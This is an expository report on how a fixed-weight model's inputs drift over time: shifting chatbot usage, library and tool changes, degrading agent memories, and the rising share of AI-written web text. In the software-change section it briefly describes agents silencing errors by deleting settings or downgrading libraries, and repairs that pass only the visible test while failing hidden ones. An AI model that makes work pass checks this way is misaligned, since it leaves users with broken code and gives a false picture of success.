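Users write much of what a fixed model receives besides retrieved documents. Both a chatbot's users and their requests can change a great deal within a year. AI companies have published detailed figures on these changes since 2025, but the figures don't measure how well an unchanged model handles the new requests.

### ChatGPT and Claude in numbers

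A year after its launch in November 2022, ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users. By the end of July 2025 it had over 700 million, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* put the number of users at more than a billion.

Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, used an automated classifier to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Work-related messages grew from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later. Other messages grew much faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion, so their share rose from 53% to 73%. The topics changed too:

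| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share of messages, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

The researchers suggest that the drop in technical help came from programmers moving to specialised coding tools, so people probably didn't program less with AI. A chatbot's mix of requests can therefore change because users take some of their requests to another product.

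ChatGPT's users have also changed since its launch. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active users.

People's use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, changed noticeably between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the March edition of the company's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The share of conversations about the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to new, more casual users and part to students' winter holidays.

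Some changes reverse within days. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a larger change than between November and February. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American tax deadline as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. An operator who tests a model on one week's requests may miss requests that return every year.

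None of these figures describes a fixed model. ChatGPT's underlying model changed several times between 2022 and 2025, and image requests jumped when OpenAI added a new image generator in April 2025. A firm that kept serving one old model would not see changes that depend on new features, but its users might bring habits from newer products.

### New users or new habits?

If new users cause most of the change, requests to a tool with a stable group of users, such as the staff of one company, should change little. But if existing users change their habits, that tool needs monitoring too.

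Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that requests to Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed more because newcomers behaved differently from the start than because existing users changed their habits. They followed about 12,000 users from April to September 2024 and compared them with a sample of all conversations. Across all conversations, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of requests to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, whose sentences, for instance, grew 6–10% longer.

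Chatterji and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT, attributing the falling share of work messages mainly to changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Both findings could be right, because the products, periods and measures differ. A group's work share can also fall while each member asks for the same kinds of thing as before, if the people who use ChatGPT for work send fewer messages and the others send more.

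There is some evidence that individual users change how they use a model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper but covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found growth in conversations where people express thoughts or feelings without asking for information or a task. These grew to about a fifth of conversations in each country, and their share also rose within individual users' own conversations.

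OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count includes every kind a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. Copilot users pursued 10–30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their recorded history than in the first. People may try something new now and then while settling into a routine.

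Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that business use of ChatGPT grew both because new firms joined and because existing customers used it more.

### A test on a year of real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum tested whether models trained on older prompts do worse on newer ones. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share what they wrote. They kept the first message and first reply from about 479,000 English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024.

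Each test compared two fine-tuned copies of the same small model. The first was trained on data from an earlier period, or from a different group of users or place, than the test prompts. The second, called the oracle, was trained on data from the same period, group or place as the test prompts, but not on the prompts themselves. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better or declared a tie.

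The researchers ran three kinds of comparison:

- Time. They sorted the prompts by date and divided them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on months 0 to 2 might answer prompts from month 5 and compete with an oracle trained on months 0 to 5.
- User group. They treated each internet address as one user and sorted users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups.
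- Place. They compared nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This produced 192 pairings of training data and test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. The table gives the average results. Its last column is MAUVE, a measure of how similar the training and test prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of samples drawn at random from the whole collection scored 0.96.

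| What differed | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

(The first three figures in each row add up to slightly less than 100%, perhaps because the judge sometimes gave no clear verdict.)

### What a 73% loss means

Seegmiller and Preum's main result is an average loss of 73%, meaning that the models lost, on average, 73% of head-to-head comparisons with their oracles. This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or how much worse the models' replies were, since a model whose replies were always very slightly worse than the oracle's would lose every comparison.

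Models trained on older prompts lost 44% of their comparisons. That is only slightly more than the roughly 42% that two equally good models would each lose, given that 16% of comparisons were ties. Excluding ties, the models trained on older prompts lost about 54%. Their disadvantage tended to grow with the gap in time. For example, one model trained on prompts from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%.

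The oracle also makes this a test of what newer training data would add, not of whether the model has declined. A model could answer this year's prompts as well as last year's and still lose to a copy trained on this year's. The result is useful to an operator deciding whether to retrain, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the current model has become less reliable.

Part of the disadvantage over time may come from the replies rather than the prompts. WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models, and if the later replies were better, the oracles had better examples to learn from.

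### Why did models lose so much more across groups and places?

Differences between the prompts can't fully explain the losses. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models lost about twice as often when tested on another group's prompts as when tested on another period's. Prompts from Tokyo and California were as similar as those from the average pair of periods (0.54), but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts still lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

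The design of the tests probably explains some of the gap. In the comparisons over time, the oracle was also trained on the earlier months, so the two copies shared much of their training data, whereas they shared none in the comparisons across groups and places.

Heavy users may explain more. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but people who sent many prompts often reused a template with small changes. An oracle could therefore have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Both published examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and one person could easily have written both. The researchers report only prompt similarity for randomly drawn pairs, but a loss rate for those pairs would have been a useful check on the method.

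Usage does differ between places. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. I would still not take 88% as an estimate of how often a general-purpose chatbot performs worse when it enters a new country.

The study has other limits. Its models were small, and each learned from 5,000 or 10,000 examples, whereas companies train frontier models on far more. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion one, but its oracle was larger too. The judge was another AI model, which may be biased toward a certain style. The data comes from one free service over roughly one year, soon after chatbots became popular, when users' habits may have been changing unusually fast.

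WildChat's users were also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even its least active users asked for creative writing in 22% of conversations and programming in 15%, compared with 3.5% and 5% for the least active Copilot users.

### How users adapt to a model

People can learn what a model does well and change their requests accordingly. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and more structured. An early one asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one told the model to act as a prompt generator for an image program and follow a set format. These examples exaggerate the average change because the researchers paired the most typical earlier prompts with later ones that least resembled the earlier data.

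Other evidence is mixed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that sentences in WildChat became slightly shorter over time, although a long prompt can consist of short sentences. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of posts on a discussion forum, found that topics about advanced use became more common while topics about basic use stayed flat or declined. People who post there are probably more enthusiastic than most users.

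Experienced users seem to get better results. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. The experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before Anthropic took its sample.

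These adaptations can raise a fixed model's failure rate, if users who get good answers bring harder problems, or lower it, if users who get bad answers rephrase, stop asking for that kind of help or leave. The mix of requests $P_t(x)$ thus depends partly on the failure rates $r(x)$ that users have already experienced. A test based on the first month's requests can become unrepresentative because the model did well on them.

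Copilot users may have given up on one task. Requests for help finding a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7% in six months, and they also became less common among individual regular users. In WildChat, models completed this kind of request least often. Users can also find more to do with a model over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages per user partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for existing abilities, which can happen even when the model is fixed.

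### Larger tasks

The clearest recent change is the growth of agents, software in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) studied individual users of Codex, its agent for coding and other work. By May 2026, 81% of these users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 26% had made one that would take more than eight hours. One such request was enough for a user to be counted, so these figures don't describe a typical request. An AI model estimated the task lengths, and The Next Web notes that no independent party has verified OpenAI's usage figures.

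Larger tasks give an unchanged model more chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them. It will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

The product seems to affect how much people delegate to a model. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had one human prompt. People delegated more in Claude Code even when both products used the same class of model. A company could therefore change the requests that reach a fixed model by putting it in a different product.

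Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured the shift toward agents on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. Responses that ended with a call to an outside tool accounted for 8.5% of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. Counting tokens makes agents look more common than counting requests would. In a sample that began in June 2026, agent and coding tasks accounted for two-thirds of tokens but only about a quarter of requests, as estimated from the average tokens per request. Programs, rather than people, write many of the inputs in such traffic.

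Ordinary chatbot users may not be delegating more. The study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan found no growth in delegation, and Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or advice grew faster than requests to perform a task. Experienced Claude users were also less likely than newer ones to hand over a whole task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* mainly compares work with other uses, rather than one year with another, although its title suggests a trend toward delegation.

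A fixed model can look better when a larger share of its requests are for information or advice. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, these requests consistently received higher quality ratings than requests to perform a task.

### What is uncertain about frontier models

The usage figures leave little doubt that requests to frontier models change from year to year. It is much less certain how much this harms one whose weights stay fixed.

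The effect could be smaller for frontier models than in Seegmiller and Preum's tests. Frontier models learn from a much wider range of requests, so fewer later requests should be unfamiliar to them. Even the small models in those tests were only slightly worse than their oracles when time was the only difference. But wide training may help less with new kinds of work. A model trained and tested mainly on short exchanges could do badly when users start giving it jobs that last for hours.

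The companies' usage studies can't show how changes in users and requests affect a fixed model's performance, because the companies changed their models during the period and mostly counted requests without grading the answers. Anthropic reports success rates, but it compares newer and older users at one point in time, so the rates don't show how one model's performance changed.

A direct test would be to give one snapshot of a frontier model requests from successive months and grade every answer against the same standard. Companies have the requests and the old models, but privacy makes human grading difficult. In OpenAI's study, for example, automated classifiers sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. An AI grader would protect privacy but bring back the problem of an unreliable judge. Outside researchers can use WildChat, but from September 2024 onward it contains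 large bursts of automated, template-based prompts, so it is a poor record of how ordinary people's requests have changed since then.

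## What happens when the software around a fixed model changes?

An agent needs other people's software for almost everything it does. It calls functions from code libraries, sends requests to online services, clicks through websites, opens files in various formats and acts within the permissions an operator has given it. The people who maintain these things revise them on their own schedules, while a fixed model keeps what it learned about the old versions. (Providers can also change the software that runs the model itself, which is a separate problem.)

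A software update can change the model's input, as when a service renames a field in the tool description that the agent reads. It can also cause concept drift. If a library drops a function, the user's request may look the same as before, but the code that used to satisfy it no longer works.

A program's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and fields it offers to other programs. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked three popular Python libraries over nine or ten versions each. Depending on the library, 33–71% of the public API appeared, disappeared or changed its parameters in that time.

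Tools built for agents change too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. In the release histories of 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. In weekly checks of servers on a public hosting platform, about 73% worked in the first week and 52% in the twelfth. A company's main tools may well be more stable than those people upload to such a platform.

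### One outdated call, step by step

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example that shows how an outdated call fails:

1. The prompt asks for a function that draws a violin plot, a chart of how values are spread, with version 0.13.0 of the library seaborn. It wants the bandwidth, which controls the smoothing, scaled to 1.5.
2. GPT-4o mini writes a call that includes `bw=1.5`, the way to set the bandwidth in older versions.
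3. By version 0.13.0, seaborn's developers had deprecated `bw`, which means they had told users to stop using it. Two new parameters, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, had replaced it.
4. A test rejects the code with a message that names both replacements. Once developers remove a parameter completely, the library itself produces an error.

In an agent, the software would add the error message to the context. The weights are the same, but the model's input now contains the correction, so on its next attempt it may write `bw_adjust=1.5` and get the right chart.

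It may also make things worse. The model could delete the setting, so that the code runs but the chart lacks part of what was requested. It could pass the value to `bw_method`, which has a different purpose, or install an old version of seaborn and break other code in the project. All of these make the error message disappear, and the agent's later steps build on the mistake.

### Results with documentation and error messages

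GitChameleon 2.0 contains 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of a library. Misra and colleagues scored the answers with hidden tests. In separate experiments, they also gave models relevant documentation or showed them the error from a failed visible test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Unaided | With retrieved documentation | After seeing the error message |
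|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Giving these models documentation removed roughly an eighth to a fifth of their failures, and showing them error messages removed about a quarter to a third. But some repairs passed only the test that had produced the error message. GPT-4.1 gained 28 points on the visible tests but only 15 on the hidden ones.

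These models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the library versions were old enough to be in their training data. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can pick the right version from several it was trained on, which is easier than using a version released after its training cutoff.

Newer models do better but still have trouble with APIs that change. Cipollone and colleagues averaged models' scores across several tasks, on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same across library versions and 86.1 on those that had changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall than the smaller ones, but their scores on changed functions fell just as fast from older library versions to newer ones.

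Giving the model a description of the required function, with the function's name removed, made it 10–20 points more accurate at choosing the right call. Adding the library's version number made no measurable difference. The description probably helped partly by telling the model what the missing code should do, so the gain doesn't measure how well documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They gave 11 models 270 changes that library developers made after December 2023, later than any of the models' training data. When the prompt included only a short note about the change, the models tried to use the new API 75% of the time, and 43% of those attempts ran. With full documentation, 66% of such attempts ran. Asking models to reason first or to check their own code added about 11 points. All the models were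 old or small by 2026 standards. Every prompt included at least the note, so the study doesn't show how the models would have done without help.

### When agents look things up and run tests

An agent can search for documentation and run its own code, so it should be able to correct much of this drift. In Misra and colleagues' tests, running code helped more reliably than search did. They tested three models with each of three search tools, with and without a sandbox, an isolated place to run programs. The sandbox raised the success rate in eight of the nine combinations, in one case from 25% to 50%. With search but no sandbox, GPT-4o solved 24–34% of the problems, compared with 49% in a single attempt without any tools.

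Access to tools doesn't guarantee that an agent benefits from them. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with internet access and a command line, solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share as the model solved alone. These results are from mid-2025, and current agents are much more capable, so they can probably repair more.

Even a skilled model can miss a software change. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If a familiar function still runs after an update, no error appears, so nothing prompts the model to check the documentation.

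Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied such silent changes in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026). In one, Python's `sum()` began to return more accurate totals, which no longer matched those a company had stored in its ledger. The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database program SQLite. For each task, they listed the repairs that could be made from a menu of code fragments and measured how many of the wrong ones a check would approve.

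When checks used typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release notes to trigger the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%, and only about 1% of correct repairs failed. An agent that runs tests can therefore miss a change if its tests were written before the change and don't trigger it.

Chen and colleagues also let models write whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input reduced the share approved from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are less certain, and the mistakes it did make seem to have been harder to catch.

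### Changed tools and redesigned websites

Most agents receive a description of each tool in the prompt, so they don't need to remember its interface. They still make mistakes when the descriptions change. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise 123 tool servers in ways that imitated real updates, and tested agents on the same tasks before and after the revisions. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

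Adding or modifying tools seriously hurt agents' performance overall, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. The revisions can look harmless. In one task, an agent must find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. The revised ticket tool adds a minimum-price option and a longer explanation of station codes, but the agent can still use it for the same search.

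Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, also found that extra tools caused most of the harm. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions and put similar but irrelevant tools on the list. To correct the errors, they had ordinary software check each call against the current description. If the call was invalid, the model received a list of the problems and tried again.

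The check and retry raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. It fixed 19 of the 22 calls that the changes had broken on the first benchmark and 33 of 45 on the second. Simply running the model again helped very little. The repairs used 33% and 47% more tokens, relative to the original attempts.

The recovery rate is high partly because nearly all of these errors, such as a missing field, broke a rule that software could check. A call with valid fields but the wrong date would pass such a check. The changes were also artificial, although most of the 11 real Notion and Stripe changes that the researchers looked up resembled them.

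*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested web agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. The content and tasks stayed the same, but a search box might move to the bottom of the page or a pop-up advertisement might appear. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read the page's text coped better, but after being fine-tuned on a single design they did badly on the others. Training on several designs helped, but a fixed model can't be trained on a redesign that happens after its release.

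### Agents whose memories grow

The software around a fixed model can also change through use. Many agents store notes about earlier sessions and put some of them into later prompts. If $M_t$ is the memory before session $t$ and $H_t$ is the conversation in that session, then

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t),$$

where $U$ is the memory software's rule for updating its notes. The model's answers depend on $M_t$, so they can get worse as the memory grows.

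Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured this with AgingBench, a benchmark they released in May 2026 and later revised with newer models. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Compression. The software summarises or rewrites its notes and loses a detail. The score is the share of early facts missing from memory after 50 sessions.
- Interference. The fact is still in memory, but similar entries get in the way. A user mentions their library membership number and later an uncle's and a cousin's, and the agent gives the wrong person's number. The score is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory.
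- Revision. A fact changes, and the agent gives an old version, such as the user's previous coworking space. The score is the share of changed facts for which this happens.
- Maintenance. Work on the system damages the memory. The researchers replaced the model that writes the notes at session 30 and counted the additional facts lost, compared with a run that kept the original model.

All four mechanisms can affect an agent whose weights stay fixed. The maintenance test swaps in a different model, but an operator can also cause maintenance losses without changing the weights, by clearing the stored notes or moving them to another system.

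The tests used artificial conversations in six settings, such as household planning and software development. Each series of 50 sessions contained about 122,000 tokens. The researchers tested ten memory systems with several models and scored the answers by fixed rules. The table gives the losses, in percentage points, for six of the systems with GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
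|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full record) | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Self-managed (the model edits its notes) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating (rewrites its notes) | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Systems that kept everything lost no facts, but they often retrieved an outdated version of a fact or the wrong person's details. Systems that repeatedly rewrote their notes kept up with changes better but lost facts that had never changed. The averages come from 18 series of sessions and varied widely, so small differences mean little.

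The maintenance losses also depend on which model takes over. A self-managed memory lost 18 points when the much older GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, and the opposite swap saved 21 points. But switching to a newer model can also increase losses. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 points more than without the swap.

Much of this decline comes from the memory software rather than the model. With the entire history in its prompt, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 94% of questions about early facts at session 50, six points fewer than at session 8. With Naive RAG it answered 62%. An operator could avoid most of the loss on simple facts by including the whole history, if it fits in the prompt and the cost is acceptable. Including the full history didn't help with questions that require counting, such as how many times a fact had changed. Accuracy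 on those fell almost to zero as the changes accumulated.

Direct questions also make agents look more reliable than they are. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to write an email to the user's nutritionist instead of asking them for the nutritionist's name, accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

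Memory can also preserve outdated knowledge of software. An agent may save a working procedure and reuse it after the tools have changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such saved skills, notes that they can stop working without anyone editing them. According to *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026), researchers have not yet tested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their memories still describe the old one.

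### New tools and wider permissions

An operator can make an old tendency more harmful by giving a model new abilities. Suppose an agent that helps tidy a shared drive picks the wrong file to delete in one of every 1,000 requests, which comes to ten mistakes a month at 10,000 requests. If the agent can only suggest deletions and a person catches nine of the ten mistakes, the company loses one file a month, but that rises to ten if the operator lets the agent delete files without review.

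In general, the expected harm is

$$H = n\,r\,(1 - c)\,s,$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $r$ is the rate of mistakes, $c$ is the share that someone catches in time and $s$ is the average harm from each of the rest. Removing the review changed $c$ from 0.9 to 0. Giving the agent access to customer records as well could raise $s$. The model's tendency to pick the wrong file, $r$, is the same throughout.

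In practice $r$ may change too, because a new tool adds text to the prompt, and additional tools caused many of the errors that Chattopadhyay et al. and Liu et al. measured. Tests run before the tool was added may not predict how the agent will behave with it. If an agent had no way to delete files during testing, for example, the tests could not show how often it would delete the wrong one.

Withholding permissions also has a drawback, because an agent finds and fixes many outdated calls by running code. A sandbox reduces this trade-off, since the agent still gets the error messages but its mistakes don't reach real files.

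## What changes when more inputs come from other AI systems?

An agent with a growing memory already reads a lot of model-written text in the form of its own notes. Fixed models are also receiving more text from other AI systems. A growing share of the documents they read, such as web pages, papers and code, is AI-written, and more AI agents now write to them directly and respond to their replies. The difference between documents and agents matters for testing because an agent reacts to what the model does, while a document stays the same.

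### How much of the web is AI-written?

Researchers estimate the AI-written share of the web with detectors, programs that score text for patterns typical of language models. Five recent studies that used detectors each counted something different. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the Common Crawl archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used only English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered newly published English pages, while *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, covered newly published English articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by whether a model wrote most of their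 prose.

| Study | What it counted | AI-written share | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% | 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages | 28% in English, 64% in other languages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% | Not reported |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | Up to 35% | None in tests on texts over 50 words | None in the same tests |
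| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% |
| He and Govindan | English websites, January–July 2026 | 21% | 0.12% of sites | About 2% of sites |

(The error rates for Visokay and colleagues are those of their main detector, Open Pangram. They corrected their 24% for such errors.)

Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the pages. In Bestvater and colleagues' July 2026 sample, AI wrote 10% of all pages but 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The overall share is lower because it includes older pages that are still online. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and those pages may not be typical. The studies also define AI-written text differently. Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote or assisted with most of it,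 whereas Visokay and colleagues include human text that a model revised.

Detector errors cause some of the remaining differences. Researchers can correct for them with the formula given earlier for the harmful-request filter, if they know how often a detector flags human-written pages and how often it catches AI-written ones. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models, so simply counting flags overstates how many bilingual pages are AI-written. For pages without English, the count would be too low, because the detector catches only 36% of AI-written text in other languages.

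Correcting for detector errors does not reconcile the two studies of Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share of English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times Bestvater and colleagues' figure for the previous month, although both used Open Pangram. If the detector flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72.5% of AI-written ones, the correction raises the lower figure only from 10% to about 13%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught 28% of AI-written pages. Bestvater and colleagues' setting probably did catch less than 72.5%, since it also flagged fewer human-written pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Until someone works out how much each difference contributes, the AI-written share of English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

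The upward trend in the AI-written share of the web is clearer than its level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share across all languages grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, which implies a rise from about 11% to 24%. For a model released at the start of that period and still in use at the end, the share would have roughly doubled since release. Thomas and colleagues found the same upturn in two collections of training text after ChatGPT's release. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles, however, has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Both patterns can be true, because the share of all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI-written text than old ones.

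A model with web search reads only the pages it opens, and these differ from the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI-written pages made up 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites and 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. They made up 29.5% of pages on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu.

In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing. Mostly machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify, and at least one such site appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the questions. They could classify less than a third of the sites Bing returned, because the others had too few suitable pages. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. The two findings concern different search engines and kinds of page, so an operator would have to check the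 results its own product retrieves.

### Papers and code

Many scientific papers are partly AI-written, which makes them harder to classify as human or AI text. Detectors that judge one document at a time are unreliable on edited text and biased against non-native writers of English, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). Researchers can instead measure how word frequencies change across a whole collection.

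Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release. One of them is "these". Extending the trend from 2018–2022, they expected it in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 but found it in 50%. Let $\beta$ be the share of abstracts written with a model's help, $q$ the observed frequency, and $p_h$ and $p_m$ the frequencies in abstracts without and with such help. Then

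$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{q - p_h}{p_m - p_h} \ge \frac{q - p_h}{1 - p_h},$$

because $p_m$ cannot exceed 1. For "these", the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Using many words together raises the estimate to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

A common older method uses only the gap $q - p_h$, which would be 17% here. This helps explain why *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates just over 12% for all papers in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues got 52% for biomedical papers from the same year. Their 89% for December 2025 also counts any paper with signs of AI help anywhere in it. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections showed such signs.

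Interpreting all these word counts requires an estimate of how people would have written without AI. Some writers may pick up words that models overuse, while others may avoid them. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that a method assuming a constant excess of such words also can't distinguish wider AI use from models becoming harder to detect.

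*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that American contributors added to open projects on GitHub in December 2024, compared with 24.3% for Germany and 11.7% for China. When given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, the study's classifier rated the AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. These estimates predate most of the recent growth in coding agents, so the current shares are probably higher.

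### Why model collapse is a different problem

Growing amounts of AI-written text have raised concern about model collapse, in which models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. One possible cause is the loss of rare material. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 documents that a model writes. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and a new model trained only on that sample would have no examples of it. Repeating the process with each new model removes more rare material.

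A fixed model can't collapse in this way, because reading a page doesn't change its weights. Its successors could, but the size of the risk is uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage occurs only when models train on text from their own predecessors or also when the text comes from many different models.

AI-written text can still affect a fixed model if it differs from the text used to test the model. Dolezal and colleagues looked for such differences in 33 monthly samples of new web pages. AI-written pages were more alike in meaning than other pages (average similarity of 0.070 versus 0.053), and their positive sentiment score was roughly twice as high. Months with more AI-written text did not have significantly more false claims, fewer outside links or more uniform writing styles.

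The result for false claims is weak evidence that AI hasn't changed the web's accuracy. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, or fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months. With so few months, a correlation also has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

The similarity result suggests a problem for models that compare sources. Five retrieved pages that agree may look like independent confirmation, even if one model wrote them all. He and Govindan found that many mostly machine-written sites share an owner, which makes the problem more plausible, but neither study tested whether such agreement leads models to wrong answers.

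### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

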